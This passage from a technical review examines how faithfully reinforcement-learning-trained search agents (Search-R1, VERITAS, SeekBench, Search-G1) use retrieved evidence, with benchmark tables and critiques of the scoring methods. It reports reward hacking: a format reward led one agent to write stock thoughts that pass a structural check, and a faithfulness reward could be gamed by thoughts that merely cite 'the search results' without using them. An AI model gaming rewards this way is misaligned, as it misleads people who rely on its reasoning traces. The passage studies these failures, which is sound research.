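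| ReSearch 7B, base | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% | 70.7% |
| ReSearch 7B, instruction-tuned | 43.5% | 71.5% | 56.7% | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| DeSA 3B | 35.2% | 36.1% | 8.1% | 68.8% | 18.2% |
| DeSA 7B | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% | 25.5% |

Accuracy does not predict the other scores well. DeSA-7B scores within a point of Search-R1 on exact match, but the judge accepted 16.0% of its thoughts about search results, compared with 56.4% for Search-R1.

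Search-R1 and ReSearch did well on the thought-to-query link, but DeSA-7B passed only 25.6% of the time on HotpotQA, which contradicts Xu and colleagues' statement that every agent did well. They don't explain DeSA's low scores. The wording of the prompt can't be the reason, because DeSA uses the same prompt as Search-R1, including the instruction to reason after every search. A plausible explanation is that DeSA writes very little about its search results, since its first stage of training rewards only retrieving the answer string.

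The choice of scoring tool matters more for DeSA than for the other agents. For DeSA-3B's queries on HotpotQA, the judge passed 36.1% and the entailment model 63.6%, and they agreed on fewer than half of the cases. On NQ, the entailment model passed 72.6% of DeSA-3B's final answers and the string match passed 45.2%, whereas for Search-R1 the string match passed more. Kappa was slightly below zero, so the two tools agreed no more often than chance. The paper attributes such gaps to the entailment model rejecting many sound short answers, but that doesn't explain this case.

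### What a reward for format did

The second row of the table is the most informative, because it changes one part of Search-R1's training. In their study of reward design, Jin and colleagues added a reward for using the tags correctly. Their 7-billion-parameter agents earned:

| | Correct format | Faulty format |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Wrong answer** | 0.4 | 0 |

Developers have good reason to want such a reward, because a base model often fails to write a valid search request. With the format reward, the average exact match of a 3-billion-parameter base model trained with PPO rose from 30.3% to 38.9%. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table gained much less, rising from 43.1% to 43.4% on average and from 48.0% to 48.8% on NQ.

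The agent's thoughts changed far more than its accuracy. On NQ, the information-to-thought score fell from 68.5% to 24.1%, and the thought-to-answer score from 80.8% to 3.2%. Xu and colleagues read the traces and found that the agent often went straight from its search results to the next query without discussing the results. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, it wrote after a search that it needed to find out who won. The agent tended to continue like this until it ran out of searches and had to answer. In this case, it gave the correct name, Wilhelm Röntgen, which its last thought had not mentioned.

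The format check tests only the trace's structure and use of tags, so a stock sentence between the right tags scores as well as a careful reading of the passages. That may be how the habit arose, though the plain outcome reward gives no credit for careful reading either. The comparison involves only one trained agent on each side, so another training run with the same reward might not produce the same habit.

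The few final answers that did pass seem to have done so partly because the string match is a weak test. In later scores covering all seven benchmarks, the format-reward agent passed the thought-to-answer test on 5.2% of NQ questions and 32.7% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. Many 2WikiMultiHopQA questions ask for a comparison between things the question names, so an agent that only repeats the question will often have written the answer already.

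### Silence and contradiction

The judge gives a zero both to the Nobel Prize agent, which did not mention its search results, and to an agent that reports the opposite of what it read. But a contradiction misleads anyone relying on the trace about the evidence, while an omission means they have to open the passages to check the answer.

An agent may use the documents even if its thoughts never mention them, because the retrieved passages remain in the model's input when it writes the answer. The format-reward agent seems to have done this. It answered 48.8% of NQ questions correctly, compared with 29.7% for a model of the same size trained without a search engine. Much of that difference probably comes from passages that the agent's thoughts never discussed.

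This matters for a claim that *Proof-of-Use* (2025) makes about search agents. It defines "tool-call hacking" as earning high reward with well-formed tool calls and correct answers while the agent's reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools returned. The format-reward agent's thoughts closely fit this description, but they don't establish that it applies, because a document can affect the agent without appearing in its thoughts. The agent's accuracy suggests that the documents did affect at least its answers.

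It can also be harmless for an agent not to mention its search results. If a search returns three irrelevant passages, an agent that tries a better query without comment has done nothing wrong, although a sentence saying the passages were irrelevant would help the reader. Xu and colleagues attribute most failures on the thought-to-query link to agents that wrote no reasoning about the next query, and they do not regard this as unfaithful. They make no similar allowance for thoughts that don't mention the search results.

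When the score serves as a training reward, it can make sense to give no credit to a step that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. *Learning to Reason Faithfully through Step-Level Faithfulness Maximization* (2026) uses a judge to check whether the evidence fully supports each reasoning step, and a step that only states a plan or restates something scores zero. Such a step may be honest, but it doesn't advance the argument, so a developer may not want to reward it. A measurement, however, should distinguish contradictions from omissions, which a yes-or-no label can't do. Search-R1's 56.4% would be far more worrying if most of the failures were contradictions than if most were omissions. The manual reading of traces suggests that omissions were common for the format-reward agent, but the mix for Search-R1 is unknown.

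### The missing comparison

This evaluation covered only agents trained by reinforcement learning. The paper also lists several methods that don't use it, including direct answering, ordinary retrieval and supervised training on examples, but reports only their exact-match scores. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the weaknesses of agents trained on outcome rewards reflect "a fundamental limitation" of such training.

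The scores don't establish that outcome reward causes the model to ignore its search results. If the untrained Qwen2.5 model, given the same prompt and search engine, ignored its results more often than Search-R1 does, that would suggest outcome reward had improved the reasoning without perfecting it. If it ignored them less often, the paper's account would look much stronger. Running the untrained model through the same judge would have tested this with fairly little extra work.

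The format-reward agent gives some evidence about the effect of training, because it has the same starting model, algorithm and training questions as Search-R1. The change of reward coincided with a 44-point drop in the information-to-thought score on NQ, while exact match barely changed. So the reward can probably have a large effect on what an agent writes about its evidence. But these data don't show whether the plain outcome reward makes that writing better or worse than it was before training.

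### Paying the agent for faithful thoughts

Xu and colleagues then turned the scores into a training reward, in a method called VERITAS. It keeps Search-R1's model, training questions and search engine, and replaces the outcome reward with a weighted sum:

reward = 1.0 × exact match + 0.05 × information-to-thought score + 0.02 × thought-to-answer score

The general formula also has a term for the thought-to-query link, but its weight was set to zero to speed up training, on the grounds that agents already did well on that link.

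Correctness still determines most of the reward, so an agent does better with a correct guess than with a well-documented wrong answer. A right answer earns 1.00 if it fails on both links and 1.07 if it passes on both, while a wrong answer with perfect scores on both earns 0.07. The added terms matter mostly between rollouts with the same result, where they reward the agent for showing that it read the passages. When Xu and colleagues raised either weight above 0.05, performance got worse.

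Calling Claude on every rollout would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a smaller model to imitate it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 27,000 examples from Search-R1 traces on NQ and HotpotQA. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 24,000 of them and tested it on the other 3,000. This distilled reward model scores only the information-to-thought link.

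The reward model imitates Claude closely, giving the same label on 89.9% of the test examples, with a kappa of 0.797. Claude gave the same label on only 92.0% when asked again, so the model had little room to do better. Before this training, the 14-billion-parameter model agreed with Claude on 75.3%.

On 100 examples that one author labelled by hand, the reward model agreed with the author on 91 (kappa 0.819), Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 87, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reward model's teacher, on 85. The six-example difference between the reward model and its teacher is too small to show that the reward model judges traces more accurately. With only 100 examples, its true rate of agreement with that author could easily be anywhere from about 85% to 95%.

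In preliminary experiments, Xu and colleagues included the faithfulness terms in the reward from the first training step. Faithfulness rose substantially, but exact match fell slightly below Search-R1's. They therefore trained on exact match alone for one pass through the data, gradually raised the weights of the faithfulness terms over the next half pass, and kept them at full strength from then on.

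The table gives the results with this delay, averaged over the seven benchmarks.

| Agent | Exact match | Information to thought | Thought to query | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 60.8% | 84.6% | 80.8% |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 43.6% | 36.3% | 76.4% | 15.0% |
| VERITAS, information-to-thought reward | 44.7% | 69.7% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| VERITAS, thought-to-answer reward | 43.9% | 65.2% | 86.0% | 86.5% |
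| VERITAS, both rewards | 44.5% | 69.3% | 85.6% | 87.0% |

The information-to-thought reward raised the information-to-thought score by 8.9 points and exact match by 1.6. It also raised the thought-to-answer score about as much as the thought-to-answer reward did, and adding that second reward to the first made almost no further difference.

From these results, Xu and colleagues conclude that faithful reasoning and accuracy reinforce each other. The scores for individual benchmarks don't fit that account very well:

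| Benchmark | Change in information-to-thought score | Change in exact match |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | +17.1 points | +0.4 points |
| TriviaQA | +7.6 | +0.9 |
| PopQA | +12.4 | +1.3 |
| HotpotQA | +10.4 | +0.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | +0.5 | +4.2 |
| MuSiQue | +4.8 | +0.5 |
| Bamboogle | +9.3 | +3.1 |

NQ had the largest gain in faithfulness and the smallest in accuracy, while 2WikiMultiHopQA had the reverse. If better use of the evidence had produced the accuracy gain, one would expect the two to rise together. The format-reward agent also gained 3.2 points of exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA even though its information-to-thought score there fell from 34.9% to 19.0%, so something other than faithful thoughts can evidently raise accuracy on that benchmark.

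About two thirds of the average accuracy gain comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle, and the gain on Bamboogle amounts to roughly four questions. A difference of 1.6 points could also be partly due to chance in training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a smaller model, two settings that should have been equivalent differed by 2.5 points. It is safer to conclude that VERITAS improved the faithfulness score without visibly reducing accuracy.

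### When the score becomes the target

Without the delay, the agent's average score for information-to-thought faithfulness was higher (76.6%, compared with 69.7% with the delay), but its accuracy was lower, and the authors rejected that run. This result and the drop in performance at higher weights show that faithfulness and accuracy can conflict, regardless of what happened at the final settings.

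Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. They suspect that an early faithfulness reward keeps the agent from exploring enough different ways of reasoning. Their training curves fit this suspicion about exploration, since without the delay the agent stayed closer to its starting model and its output became more predictable.

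Lower accuracy isn't enough to show hacking, though. An agent that had become careful about its evidence might also lose accuracy, because it would stop giving correct answers from memory when the passages didn't help. An agent that had only learned to sound careful could end up with the same pair of scores. Someone would have to read the traces or change the documents to tell the two agents apart.

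If the judge asks whether a thought considers the retrieved information, a thought can earn credit by mentioning that information without using it. Liu and colleagues' agent wrote "Based on the search results" before saying which way the Earth orbits the Sun, a fact its passages did not contain. The Louisa Goldman thought began with the same phrase. There is no evidence that the VERITAS agents learned to do this, but the reward would allow it.

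Xu and colleagues state that they used the same reward model for all later training and evaluation, which is the main weakness of the reported gain. The score that rose from 60.8% to 69.7% is therefore one that training was designed to increase. Some of the rise may be real improvement, and some may come from thoughts that the reward model wrongly accepts.

The VERITAS paper answers the charge of circularity by pointing out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the existing agents, whereas the reward model learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels. That is a fair reply for those scores, but it doesn't cover the VERITAS results. In its limitations section, the paper acknowledges that both the judge and the reward model may have biases and make errors.

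The comparison of existing agents gives a rough measure of those errors. On NQ, the reward model passed 71.2% of Search-R1's thoughts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 68.5%, and they agreed on 88.0%, so the reward model passed about 23% of the thoughts that Claude failed. The same calculation gives 19% for Search-R1 on HotpotQA and 24% for the format-reward agent on NQ. Claude is sometimes wrong, but if the reward model passes around a fifth of the thoughts that a stronger judge would fail, an agent can raise its reward by writing more such thoughts.

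Other measures in the study avoid this problem, but they don't test the same thing. Exact match scores only the answer. The thought-to-answer score rose by 6.1 points even in the run that didn't reward it, which suggests that the agent's thoughts did change, but it comes from a string match that doesn't use the documents. Rescoring the VERITAS traces with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been a better test, though not a fully independent one, since the two versions of Claude agreed on 91.5% of labels and probably share some mistakes. Labels from people who hadn't worked on the method would be better still.

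The scores also differ between the two evaluations, and the paper doesn't explain why. Search-R1 scored 71.2% on NQ with the reward model in the comparison of existing agents and 76.2% in the VERITAS comparison. The format-reward agent's thought-to-answer score on HotpotQA went from 12.2% to 23.5%. That score comes from a string match, which involves no judgement, so the two evaluations must have used different traces, or at least different samples of them. Differences within the VERITAS comparison are more trustworthy than differences between the two evaluations, but even there a few points may not mean much.

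Results from an earlier version of the paper give further reason for caution. In that version, rewarding only the thought-to-answer link improved that link slightly but lowered the average information-to-thought score from about 57% to 41%. Average exact match fell from 43.1% to 41.2%. A reward that doesn't depend on the documents carries this risk, because an agent can make its answer match its thought even when the evidence supports neither. In the revised version, the same type of reward raised the information-to-thought score from 60.8% to 65.2%. The training procedure may have changed between versions, so this isn't a clean replication. Still, the effect of such rewards is not yet dependably established, since it changed direction between versions.

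## Expert labels for every reasoning step

The three-link framework scored only trained agents, so it could not show whether training had made their use of evidence better or worse. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a benchmark called SeekBench to compare four agents trained by reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B, the model those agents started from. They conclude that training improved the agents' answers and their sense of when to answer, but made their reasoning less grounded in evidence.

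The trained agents seem to write fewer thoughts that report what they retrieved. It is much less clear whether they misreport the documents more often, because SeekBench scores both an invented fact and a plan that states no facts as zero.

The figures below come from the September 2025 preprint. In the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Shao and colleagues (2026) call SeekBench an evaluation framework rather than a benchmark, but they use the same 190 traces.

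### Labelling the traces

Three expert annotators independently labelled 190 traces, containing more than 1,800 steps, over three rounds. They started with 12 candidate labels and dropped or merged those on which kappa fell below 0.5, which left eight. The main ones are:

| Part of the trace | What the label records | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Query | How it relates to earlier queries | Initial, refined, follow-up, repeated |
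| Search results | Sufficiency | Sufficient, insufficient |
| Search results | Clarity | Clear, unclear |
| Thought | Purpose | Synthesising information, planning, assessing what is known |
| Thought | Grounding | Grounded, not grounded |

The annotators agreed well, with an overall kappa of 0.811. Shao and colleagues then gave the same task to three LLM judges. Agreement with the annotators was 0.754 for GPT-5, 0.731 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.693 for GPT-4.1. The team chose GPT-4.1-mini to label the main data set of 28,493 traces and 283,950 steps from the usual seven benchmarks.

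This is a much better check than one author labelling 100 examples. It still makes the labels look somewhat more reliable than they are, because the annotators removed the ones they couldn't agree on. The judges' kappas are also averages over several labels. Telling a plan from a summary is easier than checking every claim in a thought against a set of passages, so GPT-4.1-mini's agreement on grounding alone may well be below 0.731.

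### The evidence state and the index

SeekBench gives the search results at each turn an evidence state, which is the sum of two yes-or-no labels:

evidence state = clarity + sufficiency

Results are clear if they are unambiguous and sufficient if they contain enough to answer the query. A state of 0 means poor evidence, 1 means partial and 2 means good. A clearly written passage about the wrong person counts as partial evidence because it is clear but not sufficient.

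The reasoning quality index of a trace is the fraction of its thoughts that are grounded. A system's index is the average over its traces.

To decide whether a thought is grounded, the judge splits it into separate factual claims and looks for a passage that supports each one explicitly, in the same or nearly the same words. The thought is grounded only if every claim has such support. A thought with no factual claim is not grounded, and restating the question doesn't count as a claim with evidence.

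Suppose two agents answer the question about the birthplace of the singer behind the fragrance "Curious". They send the same queries, receive the same passages and give the same answer. Only one thought differs:

| Point in the trace | Terse agent | Score | Wordier agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before searching | I need to find the singer behind Curious. | 0 | I need to find the singer behind Curious. | 0 |
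| After the perfume passage | Next I need the singer's birthplace. | 0 | Curious is a Britney Spears perfume. Next I need her birthplace. | 1 |
| After the birthplace passage | Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi. | 1 | Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi. | 1 |

The terse agent scores 1/3 and the wordier one 2/3, so a system that produced only these two traces would have an index of 0.5. Neither agent could have scored 1, because a thought written before the first search has no evidence to match. An agent that writes one thought, searches once, and then writes another thought can score at most 0.5.

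Shao and colleagues also split the index by evidence state. For each of the three states, they multiply the share of thoughts written in that state by the share of those thoughts that are grounded, then add the products. The terse agent wrote a third of its thoughts with no evidence, and none of those were grounded. It wrote the other two thirds with good evidence, and half of those were grounded. Its index is therefore 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as before.

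### Grounding with and without training

The untrained model had the highest index in the study, only 0.27, when its prompt included a few worked examples (few-shot prompting). All four trained agents scored lower, and Search-R1 scored 0.08.

Most of the trained agents nevertheless gave better answers than the few-shot model. Shao and colleagues score answers by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. The few-shot model and DeepResearcher both scored 36.0%, compared with 38.3% for ReSearch, 39.3% for Search-R1 and 39.8% for ASearcher, an agent trained for long searches. The untrained model scored 33.5% without examples.

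The few-shot comparison has an obvious weakness. Worked examples show a model how to write its thoughts as well as how to search, so they may have taught it to state the facts it found. A comparison at the same evidence state is more informative:

| System | Grounded thoughts, partial evidence | Grounded thoughts, good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, with or without examples | 0.49 | 0.64 |
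| ASearcher | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| ReSearch and DeepResearcher | 0.47–0.51 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Search-R1 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

With partial evidence, three of the trained agents did about as well as the untrained model. With good evidence, they scored between 9 and 17 points lower. This is some sign that training harmed performance, though for those three the harm is much smaller than the paper's broad conclusion suggests. Search-R1 is an outlier, with the lowest scores of any system in both columns, although the preprint describes them as "elevated".

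When the evidence was poor, most systems scored 0.07–0.09. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign of "minimal hallucinated reasoning", but the score can't show that because invented claims and plans both score zero.

These rates also explain why even the best index is so low. The few-shot model could average 0.27 only if roughly half or more of its thoughts came when it had poor evidence. The index therefore depends heavily on how much of a trace comes before the agent finds useful evidence.

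### Summaries and plans

Search-R1's overall index is low, but its grounding varied widely by type of thought. When it synthesised information, 63% of its thoughts were grounded, which Shao and colleagues call superior, compared with 56% for ASearcher. When Search-R1 had good evidence but was planning or assessing what it knew, the figures were 15% and 12% respectively.

Search-R1 scored 0.63 for synthesis but 0.08 overall, so it must have rarely synthesised anything. Even if every other thought scored zero, synthesis could make up only about an eighth of its thoughts (0.08 / 0.63 ≈ 0.13). This figure is approximate because the study averages over traces rather than over all thoughts. Most of Search-R1's thoughts between searches must have been plans and assessments.

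This matters for the paper's main claim because a thought that synthesises information has to state some, so the grounding label comes closest to testing whether an agent reports its documents correctly on thoughts of this type. A trained agent did well on them. The low overall index seems to arise mostly because Search-R1 seldom reports what it has read, rather than because it misreports it.

Planning scored below 0.2 for every system, and Shao and colleagues call it the most significant weakness. But the judge's rules make a low score almost inevitable, because the first plan in a trace can't be grounded and a later plan passes only if the agent also restates a fact. ASearcher and ReSearch scored above 0.5 on planning once they had good evidence, so much of the apparent weakness must come from plans written before the agent had anything to cite.

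The rules can also penalize accurate assessments. If an agent correctly writes that its results don't give Jed Hoyer's date of birth, a judge that followed the prompt literally would label the thought not grounded, because no passage states that the date is missing. It would give the same label to the Search-R1 thought that claimed to have found the date, if no passage contained it. A reader deciding whether to trust the trace couldn't use the label to tell the accurate thought from the false one.

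The scoring is also biased against long summaries. If an agent gets each claim right 90% of the time, a thought with one claim passes 90% of the time, but a thought with five passes only about 59% of the time. The 0.63 for synthesis may therefore understate the share of Search-R1's individual claims that had support. Scoring each claim separately and leaving out thoughts without claims would remove most of these problems.

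Shao and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on how well agents use documents and doesn't depend on what their thoughts look like. They gave one agent the full trace and search results of another and asked it to answer without searching further. Search-R1's answers improved the most on those of the original agents, by an average of 1.27 points of F1. (A caption gives 1.06, but the five figures in the table average 1.27.) More than half of the total gain came from the untrained model's traces, where Search-R1 added 3.5 points, while it added nothing with ASearcher's traces.

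These differences are small and reported without error bars, but they fit the idea that Search-R1 can use evidence it doesn't discuss. They don't fit the paper's other interpretation, that accuracy scores underestimate the untrained model's reasoning. The untrained model's traces left the most room for improvement because its own answers were the worst. Even when Search-R1 wrote the answers from the untrained model's evidence, F1 was about 37%, compared with 39.3% when Search-R1 did its own searching.

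### The "Jack Dee" case

The preprint gives one ReSearch trace as an example of a correct answer with ungrounded reasoning. The question was "Who won the first celebrity big brother on channel 5?" An early search returned a document saying that the comedian Jack Dee won Celebrity Big Brother 1. The agent did not mention this. It wrote, "I need to clarify which Big Brother series I am referring to", and kept searching for the winner. It eventually answered "Jack Dee", which matched the reference answer.

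Shao and colleagues call the document conclusive and the extra searches unnecessary. The agent would certainly have served a reader of the trace better by reporting what the document contained. But the question mentions Channel 5, which the quoted passage doesn't. The programme moved to that channel only in 2011, so the 2001 winner is probably not the person the question asks about. The agent was right to wonder which series was meant, which may have been the most careful thought in the trace, but it failed to find out before answering.

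The name was in the search results, so the trace would still raise the agent's grounded share.

### When to answer

Training seems to help agents decide when to answer. Shao and colleagues call a trace overconfident if the agent answered without ever finding good evidence, and overcautious if it found good evidence but never answered.

| System | Overconfident | Overcautious | Calibration error |
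|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Untrained model, few-shot | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |
| All trained agents | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |

The share of overconfident traces fell by about 28 points, from 63.1% for the untrained model to 35.3% for the trained agents. Worked examples alone lowered the share by 12 points.

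Elsewhere, the preprint reports that trained agents answered before reaching sufficient evidence in 76.5% of traces. That can't be an average of the four agents' rates, since the highest is 46.1%. It may have a different denominator, but the text doesn't define one. The 35.3% figure is safer because it is close to the plain average of the four rates, 35.9%. The preprint also gives two slightly different values for DeepResearcher's calibration error, 0.305 in the text and 0.309 in the table.

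The overconfidence rate may have fallen because the agents search better, not because training taught them to wait for evidence. An agent that searches better reaches good evidence in more of its traces, so its rate falls even if it decides when to answer exactly as before. An agent that never answers has a rate of zero. Search-R1 has the lowest rate in the table, but in nearly a fifth of its traces it reached good evidence and still gave no answer, perhaps because it ran out of turns. The exact-match reward gives no credit for abstaining, so training gave Search-R1 no incentive to hold back.

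The timing of the answers supports the same conclusion. Shao and colleagues plotted how quickly agents answered in traces that had reached good evidence and in traces that had not. The two curves were close together for every system, with only a marginal improvement after training. They should be far apart if the agents were waiting for evidence.

Calibration error, which combines both kinds of mistake, hardly moved. It compares the agent with an ideal policy of answering at a turn if and only if the evidence there is good:

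calibration error = sum over evidence states of (share of turns in that state × distance between the answer rate in that state and the ideal rate)

The ideal rate is 1 when the evidence is good and 0 otherwise, and the result is averaged over traces. Search-R1 scored 0.319, slightly worse than the untrained model given examples.

The ideal policy is questionable for questions with several steps, because the judge that labels sufficiency receives only a query and its results, not the original question. In the "Curious" trace, the passage about the perfume fully answers the agent's first query, so it would presumably count as good evidence. The ideal agent would then have to answer immediately, before retrieving anything about where Spears was born, and an agent that guessed her birthplace then would not count as overconfident. This may be why trained agents were right only 31.6% of the time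 when they answered with "good" evidence.

*When Is Enough Not Enough?* (2026) uses a scheme better suited to such questions. The scheme records whether the evidence supports each condition in the question and whether the agent believes the condition has been met. When the researchers showed agents an up-to-date list of met and unmet conditions, the agents gave fewer under-verified answers and were more accurate.

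SeekBench's measure of recovery, meaning how quickly an agent gets past poor search results, also has a flaw. The published formula counts a trace as recovered once it reaches good evidence or if its final answer is correct. Read literally, this means every correct trace has recovered by its first turn, even if the agent answered from memory. Shao and colleagues point out that ASearcher has both the best recovery and the best F1, but correct answers raise both scores. Their finding that refined and follow-up queries lead to good evidence faster than repeated ones doesn't have this problem, though it isn't very surprising.

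### Knowing that the evidence is bad

An agent may answer without good evidence because it doesn't notice that the evidence is bad, or because it notices and carries on anyway. SeekBench can't separate these explanations. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separates them by controlling when the search tool fails. The researchers gave agents HotpotQA questions, with eight actions per question, and made the tool fail by returning paragraphs that belonged to other questions. They asked the agent for a one-word verdict on each result in a separate copy of the conversation, so the verdict never appeared in the agent's later context.

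The agents correctly called 97–100% of a failing tool's results useless, but rarely acted on that judgement. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions and mostly kept searching until they ran out of actions. Search-R1, a search agent trained by reinforcement learning, also largely failed to stop searching in response to the evidence.

Under SeekBench's definitions, a trace in which the agent never finds good evidence and never answers is neither overconfident nor overcautious. An agent can therefore look well calibrated by searching without success until it runs out of turns.

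Zhang and colleagues also compared decisions at the same step, which removes the effect of agents being more likely to answer late in a trace. The four open models, none of them specially trained to search, were only 2 to 11 percentage points more likely to answer if an earlier result had been useful than if every result had been useless.

The two studies disagree about what an agent should do when its search tool fails. Zhang and colleagues think it should stop searching and answer anyway. When they forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. Under SeekBench's criteria, all 284 answers would count as overconfident. Zhang and colleagues' policy makes sense if the aim is to get as many questions right as possible, but no retrieved document supports the correct answers it adds. If users need to check the answer, the agent should at least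 tell them that its searches failed.

### The questions left out

Before the main evaluation, Shao and colleagues removed two groups of questions from the benchmarks. They dropped questions that agents answered correctly without searching in at least one of three attempts, because the models had probably learned the answers in training. They also dropped questions on which an agent got full marks for a speculative answer while GPT-4.1-mini declined to answer and gave a good reason. For example, when asked who developed the CPU, an agent answered "John von Neumann", which was scored as a match, while GPT-4.1-mini replied that the retrieved text named several people but no single developer.

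This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to test searching. But both groups consist of questions that agents answered correctly without support, so SeekBench can't show how common such answers are. The filters probably also make the questions harder. Search-R1's F1 of 39.3% is below the 43.1% exact match that Jin and colleagues reported on the full benchmarks, even though F1 gives partial credit.

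Some unsupported answers remain because an agent can pass the filters by searching, finding nothing and then recalling the answer. Trained agents were right 8.4% of the time when they answered without supporting evidence and 31.6% of the time when they had good evidence. Shao and colleagues use this gap to show that their evidence state predicts accuracy. It probably does, but they had already removed many of the questions that agents could get right without evidence, which lowers the 8.4% and widens the gap.

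The omission matters more for newer models, which have memorized more. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study of models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company Xiaohongshu. On established benchmarks, agents using these models mostly searched the web to confirm answers they already had. Such an agent could earn a high reasoning quality index by reporting each page accurately in its reasoning.

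## Changing the evidence to see whether the answer changes

When an agent's memory agrees with its documents, reading the trace can't show which of them produced the answer, but rerunning part of the trace with different documents might.

The idea of changing the evidence is older than search agents. In 2021, according to *BlindToChange* (2026), Longpre and colleagues replaced the answers in question-answering passages with different ones and found that models preferred the answers they had memorized. Cheng and colleagues apply the idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Their method, Search-G1, also rewards the agent for depending on its documents. People who read the passages judged that the resulting agent gave fewer unsupported answers than Search-R1. The tests of dependence are harder to interpret, partly because an answer can change for reasons other than careful reading.

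### Deleting the passages or rewriting them

Cheng and colleagues run two tests on finished traces. In the deletion test, the model answers again with the retrieved passages removed but its thoughts kept. If the answer changes, they label the trace as dependent, and they use these labels in the training reward.

The replacement test is for evaluation. It takes correct answers that followed at least one search, finds the reference answer in the retrieved documents, and puts another name or value in its place. In the "Curious" trace, the passage might now state that Britney Spears was born in Tulsa. The agent then answers from the altered documents:

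| New answer | Class | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tulsa | Followed the change | 1.0 |
| Neither Tulsa nor McComb | Other | 0.6 |
| McComb | Invariant | 0.3 |

D-Inv is the share of these answers that are invariant, so lower is better. A second measure, TC, averages the scores in the table, but it also includes correct answers given without searching, each of which scores 1.0. An agent can therefore raise its TC by answering more questions correctly from memory. The weights of 0.6 and 0.3 are also arbitrary. Cheng and colleagues treat D-Inv as the main measure of dependence.

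The table gives NQ results for most of the agents compared. Search-R1 here is an adapted version that receives a bonus of 0.5 for answering correctly without searching.

| Agent | What the training adds | D-Inv, 3B | D-Inv, 7B | TC, 3B | TC, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted search | No training | 6.9% | 6.1% | 0.930 | 0.936 |
| Search-R1 | Outcome reward and direct-answer bonus | 4.9% | 4.6% | 0.917 | 0.932 |
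| GiGPO | Credit for individual steps | 4.7% | 4.3% | 0.935 | 0.947 |
| AgentPRM | A separate model's step scores | 4.2% | 3.7% | 0.958 | 0.963 |
| GPT-5 Judge | GPT-5's scores for evidence support | 3.8% | 3.3% | 0.946 | 0.952 |
| ARPO | Extra rollouts guided by uncertainty after a search | 5.5% | 5.0% | 0.924 | 0.931 |
| Search-E1 | Learning from its own other attempts | 5.4% | 4.8% | 0.939 | 0.947 |
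| KbPO | Scores for prior knowledge and retrieval quality | 4.3% | 3.6% | 0.955 | 0.962 |
| Search-G1 | Predicted dependence | 3.4% | 2.8% | 0.976 | 0.981 |

Three other methods, IGPO, SAAS and β-GRPO, had D-Inv between 3.8% and 5.6%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the small model's D-Inv was 8.5% without training, 5.8% with Search-R1 and 3.1% with Search-G1.

The differences are small because every agent nearly always changed its answer. For the small model on NQ, Search-G1's advantage over Search-R1 is 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 2.5. Its advantage over the best of the other methods is 0.4 points, with an interval that includes zero. The training settings for all the methods were chosen partly by TC on validation questions, so TC isn't a fully independent test.

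### Why the two tests disagree

Tests that delete the evidence show much less dependence on it than tests that replace it. In one set of 3,663 correct NQ traces from the 3-billion-parameter model, 45% of the answers stayed the same after the evidence was deleted. When it was replaced, no agent in the table kept more than 7% of its answers. The traces may come from a different stage of training, but the agents in the table differ far too little from one another for that to explain the gap.

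Both results can be right. Suppose the model remembers that Spears was born in McComb and also retrieves a passage with that fact. If the passage is deleted, the model can still answer from memory, but if McComb is changed to Tulsa, the model may follow the passage rather than its memory.

Deleting the evidence comes closer to testing whether the search was needed, while replacing it comes closer to testing whether a correction on a page would reach the user. Neither test can establish where the original answer came from when the model's memory and the document agree.

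Wallat and colleagues allow for this in their conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same one another way, such as from other evidence or memory. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful.

### Facts already copied into the thoughts

The deletion test can also miss dependence when the model's earlier reasoning already contains the fact. Cheng and colleagues checked for this with a stricter test that removes the reasoning as well as the passages. For the small model on NQ, the share of traces labelled dependent rose from 72.4% to 74.7%, and the two tests agreed on 95.3% of traces (kappa 0.88). The results on HotpotQA and for the larger model were similar.

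These figures imply that about 3.5% of the NQ traces changed from independent to dependent, while about 1.2% changed the other way. Copied facts may therefore have masked the answer's dependence on the evidence in roughly an eighth of the traces classified as independent in the ordinary test. Most of the answers that were unchanged in that test also stayed the same when the thoughts were removed. The stricter test apparently keeps the queries, which can also contain copied facts, so it may still miss some dependence.

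Another way round the problem is to test the step at which the fact would enter the reasoning. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* takes the thought and query that the agent wrote after a search and calculates how likely the model was to write them, first with the new results visible and then with attention to those results blocked:

score = (log-probability with results visible − log-probability with results hidden) / number of tokens

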